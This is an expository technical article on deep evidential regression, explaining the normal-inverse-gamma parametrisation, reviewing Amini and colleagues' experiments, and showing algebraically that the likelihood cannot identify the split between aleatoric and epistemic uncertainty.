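# Evidential regression and why its split between data noise and model uncertainty is not identifiable

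## Two kinds of uncertainty in predicting a number

Regression means predicting a number from an input, such as a house's sale price from its description. Deep evidential regression trains a neural network to output a prediction along with two separate estimates of how uncertain it is, one for noise in the data and one for uncertainty in the model itself. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Deep Evidential Regression*, and chemists soon applied it to tasks such as screening candidate antibiotics (Dai, Adhikari and Wen, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*). However, the training data determine only how large the two estimates are together, not how much belongs to each.

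### From a predicted mean to a predicted variance

The simplest regression network has a single output, and training adjusts its weights to minimize the average squared difference between this output and the actual outcome. It learns to predict the average outcome for each input. If houses with similar descriptions sell for between 200,000 and 300,000, the network outputs a number near 250,000, which doesn't show how much the prices vary.

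In the mid-1990s Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added a second output for the variance. They assumed that each outcome y comes from a Gaussian whose mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) both depend on the input x, and trained the network to minimise the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

L = ½ log(2πσ²(x)) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The second term penalizes errors, but less where the predicted variance is large. The first term penalizes large variances, so the network can't minimize the loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. Training requires no target for σ²(x). Nix and Weigend showed that the gradient for the variance output is the one you would get by training a separate network on the first network's squared errors, so the variance output moves towards the average squared error near x.

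This works well when the assumptions hold. In the paper's synthetic test, the true curve was sin(3x)·sin(5x), with Gaussian noise whose variance ranged from 0.02 to 1.02 along the curve. After the model was trained on 1,000 points, 67.0% of its errors on 100,000 new points fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian.

But the average squared error near x comes from both the noise and the gap between the network's mean and the true mean, and Nix and Weigend stated that their variance output is the sum of the two. Early in training, the network has large errors wherever it has not yet learned the curve. If the variance output adapts too soon, it rises there as if the data were noisy, and the mean output largely stops learning in those regions. Nix and Weigend avoided this by training the mean first, then the variance,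 then both together.

In their second dataset, a record of a laser's intensity, they could separate the two parts of the sum because they knew beforehand how large the noise was. The only appreciable noise was rounding, an error of at most 0.5 either way. Where the network predicted a standard deviation of several units (the largest was 6.92), they could attribute the excess to a poor fit. Without that knowledge, the 6.92 could just as well have been noise.

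The variance output also doesn't reflect how many training examples support a prediction, which matters more here. Suppose the network has 5,000 training examples around one input and five around another, and the squared errors average 4 in both places. The loss is smallest with σ² = 4 in both, although anyone would trust the first prediction more. At an input far from all the training data, the loss doesn't directly constrain either output, so both depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. Amini and colleagues call a network trained this way "oblivious" to the second kind of uncertainty.

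### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself and would remain if the true relation between input and outcome were known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge of that relation, and more data can reduce it. In their survey of evidential methods, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, locate the two in the standard Bayesian formula for a prediction,

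p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ,

where θ stands for the unknown parameters of the model. The first factor is the spread of outcomes under one fixed model, which is aleatoric. The second is the spread of belief over models, which is epistemic and narrows as data come in.

For a Gaussian outcome the unknowns at a given input are just μ and σ². Write the outcome as y = μ + noise. The noise has mean zero whatever μ is, so it is uncorrelated with μ and the variances add:

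Var(y) = E[σ²] + Var(μ)

This is the law of total variance for the Gaussian case. E[σ²] is the aleatoric part and Var(μ) the epistemic part, and Dai and colleagues give their sum as the total uncertainty of an evidential network. The aleatoric term is an expectation over the learner's distribution for σ², so it is itself an estimate and can be badly wrong when the learner has little data.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, distinguish the two terms by how they respond to more data. In theory, epistemic uncertainty depends on the sample size, while the noise level does not. They add that in practice the two can be correlated, and that separating them without prior assumptions is often ambiguous.

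### A distribution over means and variances

To compute E[σ²] and Var(μ), one needs a probability distribution over the pair (μ, σ²). The usual choice is the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, or NIG, which has four parameters: γ, ν, α and β. Drawing from it takes two stages. First draw a variance σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers, with parameters α and β. Then draw a mean μ from a Gaussian centred on γ with variance σ²/ν. The pair now defines one Gaussian, from which one can draw an outcome y. When α is greater than 1, the quantities of interest have simple formulas:

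E[μ] = γ, E[σ²] = β/(α − 1), Var(μ) = β/(ν(α − 1)) = E[σ²]/ν

The prediction is γ. β sets the scale of the noise, and α sets how concentrated the distribution over that scale is. ν is the ratio of aleatoric to epistemic uncertainty, so at ν = 100 the epistemic part is a hundredth of the aleatoric.

Statisticians favour the NIG because it is the conjugate prior for a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance. That means that if beliefs about (μ, σ²) start as an NIG and some observations arrive, Bayes' rule returns another NIG, with new values of the four parameters. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, derives the update. For n observations with average ȳ, in the notation used here:

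- ν becomes ν + n
- γ becomes (νγ + nȳ)/(ν + n)
- α becomes α + n/2
- β becomes β + ½ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + nν(ȳ − γ)²/(2(ν + n))

The new γ is a weighted average of the old γ and the data, with the old γ counting as ν observations, which is why Murphy calls ν the "equivalent sample size" of the prior. Each real observation also adds one to 2α. Researchers therefore commonly read the NIG as a record of imagined past observations, with the mean estimated from ν of them and the variance from 2α. "Evidence" in evidential regression refers to these counts. Amini and colleagues calculate the total as 2ν + α, but Meinert and colleagues point out that ν + 2α would fit this reading better.

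### Weighing a pebble

Suppose we weigh a pebble of unknown weight on a scale of unknown precision. Before any weighing, we set γ = 10 grams, ν = 1, α = 2 and β = 4, which is a vague guess of 10 grams with E[σ²] and Var(μ) both equal to 4. Five weighings then give 12, 14, 13, 11 and 15 grams. The last two rows of the table show the results if each of these readings occurred ten or a hundred times, respectively.

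| Readings so far | γ | ν | 2α | E[σ²] | Var(μ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.00 | 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 (12 g) | 11.00 | 2 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| 2 (14 g) | 12.00 | 3 | 6 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| 3 (13 g) | 12.25 | 4 | 7 | 3.35 | 0.84 | 4.19 |
| 4 (11 g) | 12.00 | 5 | 8 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| 5 (15 g) | 12.50 | 6 | 9 | 3.64 | 0.61 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 12.94 | 51 | 54 | 2.25 | 0.044 | 2.29 |
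| 500 | 12.99 | 501 | 504 | 2.03 | 0.004 | 2.03 |

As readings accumulate, Var(μ) approaches zero, while E[σ²] fluctuates at first and then settles near 2, the average squared deviation of the readings from their mean of 13. Var(μ) does not fall at every step. The fifth reading, 3 grams above the running estimate, raises it from 0.60 to 0.61, because a surprising value raises the estimate of the noise and Var(μ) is that estimate divided by ν. The noise is also still poorly known after five readings. The updated NIG puts 95% of its probability on σ² between roughly 1.3 and 9.4. Murphy advises readers to remember this width whenever someone claims to have "fit a Gaussian" to data.

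The split depends on ν, the ratio of the two uncertainties. The update adds the number of readings, n, to ν, regardless of their values. The calculation can divide the total uncertainty because we know how many readings share one mean and one variance.

### One outcome per input

A regression dataset rarely has many observations of the same input. A thousand houses have a thousand descriptions, each with its own μ(x) and σ²(x), and usually one sale each. The pebble was in the same position after its first weighing, when the reading was 12 grams and the guess was 10. A single discrepancy of 2 grams cannot show whether the scale is noisy or the guess was off. The update still gave twice as much aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic, because the prior had ν = 1. With ν = 9, the same reading would have produced a ratio of ten to one. Meinert and colleagues make the general point that the squared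 deviation at a single input is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and that separating them requires an assumption about how smoothly they vary with x, plus prior knowledge of at least one of the two.

Smoothness does help. Nix and Weigend's network recovered the noise level from synthetic data with essentially no repeated inputs, because neighbouring points served as near-repeats of one another. But smoothness does not determine ν, because the number of neighbours that count as observations of the same quantity depends on how fast the true curve may bend, which is part of what the learner does not know. Measuring each input several times would give a count, as it did for the pebble, but most datasets contain no such repeats. An evidential network therefore has no count from which to set ν. It outputs ν, along with γ, α and β, as a learned function of the input, so whether ν is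 right depends on the training loss.

### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. The simplest failure takes two lines:

Suppose many noisy measurements of a + b average 10. Then a = 3 and b = 7 fit perfectly, and so do a = 9 and b = 1.

More measurements will determine the total of 10 more precisely, but they will never favour one pair over the other. This problem differs from having too little data, because even an infinite amount would not solve it. A different kind of measurement can, since anyone who observes a separately can subtract it from the total to get b. Nix and Weigend were in this position with the laser, where they knew the noise.

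*Collinearity of predictors in regressions*, a chapter in the manual for Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, sets up this example with Gaussian data whose mean is the sum of two parameters. Adding any constant to one parameter and subtracting it from the other leaves the probability of the data unchanged. A companion chapter, *Problematic Posteriors*, fits the model to 100 data points and estimates the sum at about 0.16, with a 90% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.33. The interval for the first parameter alone runs from −2,300 to 6,000, and those limits reflect only where the sampling algorithm happened to stop.

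Users can at least notice a result that absurd. The problem is harder to see once the model includes a prior belief that each parameter lies near zero, give or take 10. The interval for the first parameter then shrinks to between −12 and 12, while the estimate of the sum hardly changes. In *Unidentified*, an online worked example of the same model, the standard deviation of each parameter falls from 10 before the data to 7.05 after. This drop occurs even though the data inform only the sum. Fixing the sum of two independent quantities with equal variance halves the variance of each, which reduces a standard deviation of 10 to about 7.07, but the difference between them stays as uncertain as it was under the prior.

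The total variance of an outcome is also a sum, with E[σ²] in place of a and Var(μ) in place of b. A network that outputs both terms always gives a definite number for each, and these numbers can look as reasonable as the 7.05 even if the data had no bearing on how the total was split.

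## How deep evidential regression works and what its authors reported

Amini and colleagues wanted to estimate both uncertainties from one run of one network. They had robotics in mind, where there may be no time for sampling. The established ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty took more computing time at every prediction. Bayesian neural networks put a probability distribution over every weight and sample from it many times. Dropout sampling repeats a prediction with random units switched off. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks, five by default, from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a mean and a variance. The variance of their combined prediction is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means, which measures how far the networks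 disagree.

Their idea came from classification, where a network can output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities, just as an NIG is a distribution over Gaussians. In 2018 Malinin and Gales trained such "prior networks", using out-of-distribution examples (inputs unlike the ordinary training data) to teach the network when to be uncertain. In the same year, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir trained without such examples, treating the Dirichlet's parameters as evidence for each class and penalising evidence for the wrong ones. Amini and colleagues replaced the Dirichlet with an NIG and also trained on ordinary data only, because for most tasks it is hard to specify a reasonable set of unfamiliar inputs in advance.

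### Four outputs per target

An ordinary regression network needs only a new last layer, with four output units for each target instead of one. If the raw outputs are z₁ to z₄, then

γ = z₁, ν = softplus(z₂), α = softplus(z₃) + 1, β = softplus(z₄)

where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). This function is positive for every z, so ν and β can't become negative. The added 1 keeps α above 1, where the formula for the expected noise variance holds.

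The prediction is γ, the aleatoric uncertainty is β/(α − 1) and the epistemic uncertainty is β/(ν(α − 1)), as for any NIG.

A network whose raw outputs all start at zero has ν = β = 0.69 and α = 1.69 before training. Its initial aleatoric uncertainty is therefore 1, and its initial epistemic uncertainty is 1.44.

### Fitting the outcomes

Nobody observes μ or σ², only y, so the loss has to average over the values that the NIG allows. For a fixed σ², the mean μ is Gaussian around γ with variance σ²/ν, and the noise adds a further σ². This makes y Gaussian around γ with variance σ²(1 + 1/ν). Averaging over the inverse-gamma distribution of σ² then turns the Gaussian into a Student-t distribution:

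p(y | γ, ν, α, β) = St(y; γ, β(1 + ν)/(να), 2α)

The last three arguments are the centre, the squared scale and the degrees of freedom. A Student-t has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the difference shrinks as the degrees of freedom grow. The variance of this Student-t is β(1 + ν)/(ν(α − 1)), the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties.

Statisticians call this averaged probability the marginal likelihood. Training minimises its negative logarithm,

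L_NLL = ½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log(ν(y − γ)² + Ω) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½))

with Ω = 2β(1 + ν) and Γ the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. As in Nix and Weigend's loss, a wider distribution makes large errors cheaper and small errors more expensive.

Amini and colleagues describe the NIG as an estimate of a posterior, meaning a distribution that takes the data into account. But unlike the pebble calculation, the training never applies Bayes' rule to μ and σ². Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to make the observed outcomes more probable. In their supplement, Amini and colleagues call this type II maximum likelihood, the usual name for fitting a prior's parameters to data. Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, pointed out that the likelihood alone does not determine how the total uncertainty is divided between data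 noise and model uncertainty.

The first version of the paper, from 2019, used a different fitting term, the logarithm of the expected squared difference between the actual outcome and one drawn from the model. Amini and colleagues found it more stable in training than the likelihood. This expectation equals (y − γ)² plus the total variance, so shrinking the predicted variance lowers the loss however noisy the data are. The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 trains with the Student-t likelihood instead.

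### Penalising evidence where the prediction is wrong

Amini and colleagues added a second term, the evidence regulariser:

L_R = |y − γ| (2ν + α)

The full loss is L_NLL + λL_R, where the user chooses the weight λ. The bracketed term in L_R is the paper's count of total evidence. L_R penalizes high evidence heavily where the prediction is far off and hardly at all where it is close.

The more conventional choice would have been a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Sensoy and colleagues had used one to pull misleading evidence towards a uniform Dirichlet. The regression counterpart would pull the NIG towards an NIG with zero evidence, ν = α = 0. Amini and colleagues rejected this for two reasons.

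First, the divergence is undefined, because its formula requires dividing by zero or evaluating Γ(0). Replacing zero evidence with a tiny amount ε makes the divergence finite, but it grows without limit as ε shrinks. The mean contributes ½(ε/ν − 1 + log(ν/ε)), in which the logarithm is the term that diverges. The formula printed in the supplement omits this logarithm. When Amini and colleagues tried using a small ε, the results were so sensitive to its value that no value of λ gave the effect they wanted.

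Second, they wanted to remove evidence only where it was misleading. In classification, the training label gives the correct class, and the few remaining classes can be listed and penalised. In regression, every real number other than the target is wrong, so the penalty instead multiplies the evidence by the size of the error.

The penalty applies only at training points, though, because computing it requires a y to compare with γ. It never directly lowers the evidence at an input far from the data.

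### One training point

Suppose the network outputs γ = 0, ν = 1, α = 3 and β = 2 for some input, the actual outcome is y = 2, and λ = 0.01.

- The aleatoric uncertainty is 2/(3 − 1) = 1. The epistemic uncertainty is 1/1 = 1, and the total is 2.
- The Student-t has 6 degrees of freedom and a squared scale of 4/3.
- Ω is 8, so the negative log-likelihood is 0.572 − 6.238 + 8.697 − 0.508 = 2.52.
- The penalty is 2 × (2 + 3) = 10, which λ reduces to 0.10.
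- The loss for this point is 2.62.

The error of 2 exceeds the predicted standard deviation of 1.41, so training on this point widens the predicted distribution. The slope of the negative log-likelihood is 0.33 with respect to ν and −0.33 with respect to β, so gradient descent lowers ν and raises β. Lowering ν increases only the epistemic part, while raising β increases both parts by the same factor. The penalty adds 0.04 to the slope for ν and 0.02 to the slope for α, but nothing to the slope for β. If the outcome had been 0.1, the penalty would have added only 0.005 to the loss.

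### Two loose steps in the derivation

Amini and colleagues introduce the NIG by assuming that μ and σ² are independent, so that their joint distribution factorises as q(μ)q(σ²). Under an NIG they are dependent, because μ has variance σ²/ν given σ² and is therefore more spread out when σ² is large. The error is harmless because the Student-t likelihood and the uncertainty formulas follow from the NIG itself, without using the independence assumption.

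The count of evidence matters more. In the 2019 version, Amini and colleagues attributed ν imagined observations to the mean and 2α to the variance, for a total of ν + 2α. The NeurIPS reviewers also saw this count. In the published paper, they attribute ν observations to the mean and α to the variance but give the sum as 2ν + α, which doesn't follow from either version's attributions. Meinert and Lavin were the first to argue for returning to ν + 2α, though Meinert and colleagues kept the published form in their experiments for consistency.

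One reviewer asked why the evidence should be a sum and not an average. Amini and colleagues replied, correctly, that λ absorbs any constant rescaling, but no choice of λ turns 2ν + α into ν + 2α. The published form, 2ν + α, penalises ν twice as strongly as α, and ν + 2α would reverse that weighting. At the training point above, switching to ν + 2α would raise the penalty from 0.10 to 0.14 and halve its gradient with respect to ν from 0.04 to 0.02. Since ν is the ratio of aleatoric to epistemic uncertainty, the choice of form affects how the network divides total uncertainty between the two.

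### The cubic curve

The first experiment used synthetic data, y = x³ plus Gaussian noise. Amini and colleagues trained on inputs between −4 and 4 and tested between −6 and 6, so the outer parts of the test range had no training data. The network had three hidden layers of 100 units, and λ was 0.01. They compared the network's aleatoric uncertainty with that of a Gaussian mean-and-variance network, and its epistemic uncertainty with that of a five-member ensemble.

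The results are plots, without a numerical score. Inside the training range, all methods estimated similar aleatoric uncertainty. Outside it, the regularised evidential network's epistemic uncertainty grew as x moved away from the data, as it should.

Some details of the setup are unclear. Amini and colleagues say it is identical to the one used in earlier work, including that of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who used 20 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 3 (a variance of 9). But Amini and colleagues write the noise as N(0, 3), which would normally mean a variance of 3, and their batch size of 128 suggests far more than 20 points. Meinert and colleagues re-ran the experiment with 1,000 points and a variance of 9.

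The noise in the generated data was known exactly, so the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty could be checked against it. Amini and colleagues wrote that all the methods captured this uncertainty accurately within the training range, but they gave no estimate to compare with the true value. They had no reference value for epistemic uncertainty. The plots therefore support only the claim that epistemic uncertainty is higher for inputs outside the training range than for inputs inside it, on one curve and up to a distance of 2 from that range.

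The supplement repeats the experiment with different values of λ. As λ decreased, the epistemic uncertainty outside the training range fell towards zero. As λ increased, it grew, while the aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the regulariser is necessary, as Amini and colleagues argued, but it also means that the epistemic uncertainty at x = 6 depended on a setting the user picks. Amini and colleagues judged 0.01 a good choice for this problem but gave no criterion for choosing λ on another. In the published paper, they list the tuning of λ among the method's main limitations.

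### Nine tabular datasets

The second experiment used nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that many papers on uncertainty use for comparison. Amini and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test sets 20 times, retrained the network each time and averaged the results. They took the accuracy and likelihood figures for dropout and ensembles from the earlier papers on those methods, which had followed the same procedure. In the table, RMSE is the root mean squared error of the prediction and NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the test outcomes. Lower is better for both.

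| Dataset | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble | RMSE, evidential | NLL, dropout | NLL, ensemble | NLL, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.97 | 3.28 | 3.06 | 2.46 | 2.41 | 2.35 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 6.03 | 5.85 | 3.04 | 3.06 | 3.01 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 2.09 | 2.06 | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| Kin8nm | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.95 | −1.20 | −1.24 |
| Naval | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.80 | −5.63 | −5.73 |
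| Power | 4.02 | 4.11 | 4.23 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 2.81 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 2.63 |
| Wine | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.03 |

Amini and colleagues say the evidential network performed best on NLL for every dataset, counting ties within statistical error. It had the best average NLL on seven of the nine, often by a margin smaller than the reported error. Dropout had the lowest RMSE on six. The evidential network was more clearly ahead on speed, taking about 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with roughly 3 to 4 for five dropout samples or five ensemble members, even though Amini and colleagues ran those in parallel.

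These are respectable results for a single network. They evaluate γ and the Student-t distribution around it, so they are evidence about the total uncertainty. NLL doesn't measure how much of the spread is aleatoric and how much is epistemic, and the datasets' noise levels are unknown, so the split can't be checked against them either.

### Depth from a single photograph

In the largest experiment, the network estimated depth at every pixel of an indoor photograph. The training data came from NYU Depth v2, which has more than 27,000 pairs of images and depth maps, and the network output four maps per image, one for each NIG parameter. The supplement gives results for ensembles with 2 to 50 members and dropout with 2 to 50 samples. With five members or samples, the RMSE was 0.024 for the evidential network, 0.023 for the ensemble and 0.031 for dropout. The NLL was −1.13, −1.08 and −1.23, in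 the same order, so dropout did best, but the differences are small compared with the variation that Amini and colleagues report.

The evidential network took 0.003 seconds per prediction, the ensemble 0.010 and dropout 0.031. It also had a fifth as many parameters as the ensemble. The gap narrows for smaller ensembles. One with two members took 0.005 seconds and reached an RMSE of 0.026.

Amini and colleagues then tested whether the network's uncertainty was higher where its errors were larger. As they discarded more of the most uncertain pixels, the error on the remaining pixels fell steadily, so the uncertainty ranking helped identify where the network was wrong. They also measured calibration, which is how closely the share of outcomes inside each prediction interval matches its stated level (a 90% interval should contain 90% of outcomes). The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential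 network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout.

The supplement presents these as calibration results for epistemic uncertainty, which is odd because a measured depth differs from γ through noise as well as the model's mistakes. If the split were right and the noise not negligible, intervals built from Var(μ) alone would be too narrow and would fail the calibration test. Intervals built from the total uncertainty could pass, but that would support at most the total, not how it is split.

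The supplement compares the evidential maps of aleatoric uncertainty with those of a network that predicts a Gaussian mean and variance. Both highlight mirrors and dark areas, where depth is hard to determine from the image. The comparison is visual and tests one estimate against the other.

### Unfamiliar and altered images

Amini and colleagues tested the networks trained on indoor scenes with out-of-distribution images, using outdoor driving scenes from the ApolloScape dataset. They scored each image by the average entropy of its predictions, a measure of spread, and used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well this score separated outdoor from indoor images. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen outdoor image scores higher than a randomly chosen indoor one. It was 0.99 for the evidential network, 1.0 for the ensemble and 0.99 for dropout.

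All three methods nearly solved the task, so it can't show which is best. Indoor and outdoor images look very different, and a harder pair of datasets might have separated the methods. One reviewer of "Deep Evidential Regression" found the out-of-distribution results unconvincing for this reason. Still, the evidential network matched the ensemble without any outdoor images in training. But predictive entropy ordinarily reflects the whole spread of a prediction, so a high score doesn't show that epistemic uncertainty in particular rose.

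Amini and colleagues also altered indoor images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. As the alterations grew stronger, the evidential network's errors and uncertainty rose together, often in the same parts of the image. They intended this as another test on unusual inputs, not as a defence against attackers. A reviewer noted that this kind of attack is easy to detect and asked for attacks designed to evade the uncertainty estimate. Amini and colleagues considered such attacks outside the paper's scope.

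### Noise in the middle of the data

The same reviewer had a more basic objection, that the regulariser would mix aleatoric uncertainty into the epistemic estimate. The regulariser multiplies evidence by error, much as the Gaussian loss multiplies squared error by precision, the inverse of the variance. Once the network has learned the curve, the large errors that remain come from noisy regions, where similar inputs have different outcomes. The regulariser should therefore lower the evidence in those regions, but there is no obvious reason for it to do so where data are missing.

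The reviewer proposed an experiment that could settle the point. It would add a lot of noise in the centre of the training range, where data are plentiful, and check whether the epistemic uncertainty stays near zero there. Amini and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on the cubic curve, with noise that increased towards the centre, and reported that the network separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

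This experiment comes closest of the original ones to testing the split against a known answer, but Amini and colleagues changed the regulariser for it. They replaced the error |y − γ| with the standard score, the error divided by a standard deviation, so that a noisy region no longer gets a larger penalty merely because its errors are larger. That is a sensible response to the objection, but it means this experiment used a different loss from the others, and they didn't report the same test with the original penalty. The evidence is again a plot, and they didn't compare either uncertainty with a reference value.

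In their reply, Amini and colleagues conceded that the method does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, but defended it with their experimental results. The reviewer accepted that they had shown some separation and raised the paper's score, but still called the method's success "a serendipitous coincidence". The reviewer also asked whether the network would still separate the two uncertainties after much longer training, which none of the published experiments had tested. The other reviewers were more favourable. The meta-review recommended acceptance because the method was simple, came with usable code and could match deep ensembles with less computation per prediction, but it listed the theoretical justification as a weakness.

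## Why the likelihood cannot fix the split

An evidential network has four outputs, but the probability it gives to an outcome depends on only three combinations of them. The outputs can therefore change in a way that moves variance between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates without changing the probability of any outcome, so no outcome is evidence for or against a particular split. The penalty that Amini and colleagues added to the likelihood favours one split, but it favours the same one regardless of the data.

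### The equal-likelihood curve

The network fits a Student-t density with centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom and squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να). The outputs ν and β affect only the squared scale, and only through one combination:

c = β(1 + 1/ν)

The squared scale is then c/α, so γ, α and c determine the density completely. Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, a paper on uncertainty in CT scans, writes the negative log-likelihood in these terms:

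L_NLL = log Γ(α) − log Γ(α + ½) + ½ log(2πc) + (α + ½) log(1 + (y − γ)²/(2c))

This is the same function that Amini and colleagues minimise. Their Ω equals 2νc, and substituting this into their formula gives three log ν terms, whose coefficients −½, −α and α + ½ add up to zero.

The derivation of the Student-t leads to the same result. For a fixed σ², y has variance σ²(1 + 1/ν). Someone who sees only y can't tell how much of that variance comes from the mean μ, because a Gaussian whose mean is also Gaussian is a wider Gaussian. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Identifiability of infinite location-scale Gaussian mixtures*, use this identity as an elementary way to rearrange means and variances without changing the distribution of outcomes. Multiplying an inverse-gamma variable by 1 + 1/ν multiplies its β by the same factor, so the widened variance has an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters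 α and c = β(1 + 1/ν). The distribution of y therefore depends on ν only through c.

Now hold γ, α and c fixed. For every ν > 0, setting β = cν/(1 + ν) gives the same distribution for y. These settings form the equal-likelihood curve, and along it

total variance = c/(α − 1), aleatoric share = ν/(1 + ν), epistemic share = 1/(1 + ν).

The curve contains every split except all noise and no noise. The loss for a whole dataset sums one such term per outcome, so it is just as flat.

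### One outcome, three splits

Take the training point from before, where the network outputs γ = 0, ν = 1, α = 3 and β = 2 and the outcome is y = 2. Here c = 4, and the negative log-likelihood is −0.508 + 1.612 + 1.419 = 2.52. Two other points on the same curve give very different splits:

| ν | β | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.52 |
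| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.52 |
| 1/9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.52 |

Data noise makes up 90% of the variance in the top row, while model uncertainty makes up 90% in the bottom row. If the outcome had been 10, the fit would have been much worse, but equally bad in all three rows (10.21).

At ν = 1, β rises along the curve by one unit per unit of ν, so the slopes of 0.33 for ν and −0.33 for β cancel, and the gradient along the curve is zero. Gradient descent on the likelihood can improve c, but once c is right, it does not move the parameters toward any one of these rows over the others.

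### What the penalty does along the curve

The evidence regulariser does distinguish the rows. With λ = 0.01, the penalty λ|y − γ|(2ν + α) is 0.42 at ν = 9, 0.10 at ν = 1 and 0.064 at ν = 1/9. The full losses are 2.94, 2.62 and 2.59, so the bottom row has the lowest loss.

The setting with the smallest ν would have the lowest loss for other outcomes too. Only the penalty changes along the curve, and its slope with respect to ν is 2λ|y − γ|, which is positive unless the prediction is exactly right. With an outcome of 0.1, the three penalties shrink to 0.021, 0.005 and 0.003 but stay in the same order. The loss therefore keeps falling as ν goes to 0, where the penalty in the example approaches 0.06. β and the aleatoric uncertainty also go to 0, while the epistemic uncertainty approaches the full total of 2.

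The loss never reaches this limit because ν must be positive. Meinert and Lavin point out that the minimum is both numerically unstable and useless, because it drives the ratio of aleatoric to epistemic uncertainty to zero.

This result would be absurd for the pebble. After 500 readings, Bayes' rule left almost no doubt about the weight, but the limit of the regularised loss would imply a perfectly precise scale and a variance of about 2 in our uncertainty about the weight.

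Small changes to the penalty don't help. Counting the evidence as ν + 2α leaves the slope positive. Dividing the error by the width of the Student-t, √(c/α), doesn't change the slope's sign either, because this width is constant along the curve.

Lowering λ doesn't help either, because no value gives a stable compromise. At λ = 0 every split is equally good, and for any positive λ, however small, the loss is minimised as ν → 0. Yet when Amini and colleagues varied λ on the cubic curve, the aleatoric uncertainty inside the training range barely changed and resembled that of an ordinary Gaussian network. At the minimum of the loss it would have been zero, so their networks must have stopped well short of the minimum. The loss alone therefore can't explain the split they reported.

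*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) concludes that the empirical success of evidential methods is probably an artefact of optimisation. The algebra supports part of this conclusion, because it shows that the minimum cannot be the source of any good split. Experiments are needed to show what training does instead.

### How Meinert and colleagues state the problem

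Meinert and colleagues reach the limit by differentiating the log-likelihood. The derivative with respect to ν is zero if β changes in proportion to 1/(1 + 1/ν), so sending ν to zero along this path lowers the regularised loss "independent of the data". They explain this by describing the likelihood as a projection of the NIG. Averaging over μ and σ² reduces four parameters to three, so fitting the likelihood cannot recover all four.

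Their result is correct for ν, but they overstate it when they say that a loss one can minimise independently of the data carries no information about the NIG parameters. The values of γ, α and c that minimise the loss depend on the data, and a network can learn a good prediction and a good total variance this way. The data leave only the position along the curve undetermined.

This paper and the earlier one also differ in wording. Meinert and Lavin wrote that the evidence regulariser breaks the degeneracy, while Meinert and colleagues wrote that it leaves the overparameterisation unresolved. Both descriptions fit the same algebra, because the regulariser penalises some points on the curve less than others but leaves the likelihood as flat as before. Wang (2026), in *ELVAE*, therefore considers it imprecise to say that regularisation simply "breaks" the invariance.

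### Choosing a point and learning it

A penalty that avoids ν = 0 is easy to design, but its formula would determine the split. Suppose the penalty divided the error by the aleatoric standard deviation, √(β/(α − 1)), instead of the width of the Student-t. The penalty would then be large for small ν, because the aleatoric standard deviation shrinks to zero along with ν. For α = 3, the penalty would be smallest at ν ≈ 0.65, where 39% of the variance is aleatoric. This looks more reasonable than 0%, but it would be 39% for every outcome and every value of c.

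A more principled penalty has the same problem, though less obviously. *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder* (Wang, 2026) analyses a network that compresses an image into a few hidden numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Each hidden number has an NIG, and the loss includes the KL divergence from this NIG to a fixed prior NIG. The prior has some evidence, so the divergence is finite, unlike the one Amini and colleagues rejected. The hidden number takes the place of y, and the same equal-likelihood curve appears.

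Wang proved that the divergence has exactly one minimum on each curve and derived a formula for it. The minimum gives ν a definite, finite value that varies from input to input, but this does not solve the problem, because the formula contains only γ, α, c and the parameters of the prior. The ratio of the two uncertainties therefore depends only on quantities that the likelihood had already determined and on the assumed prior.

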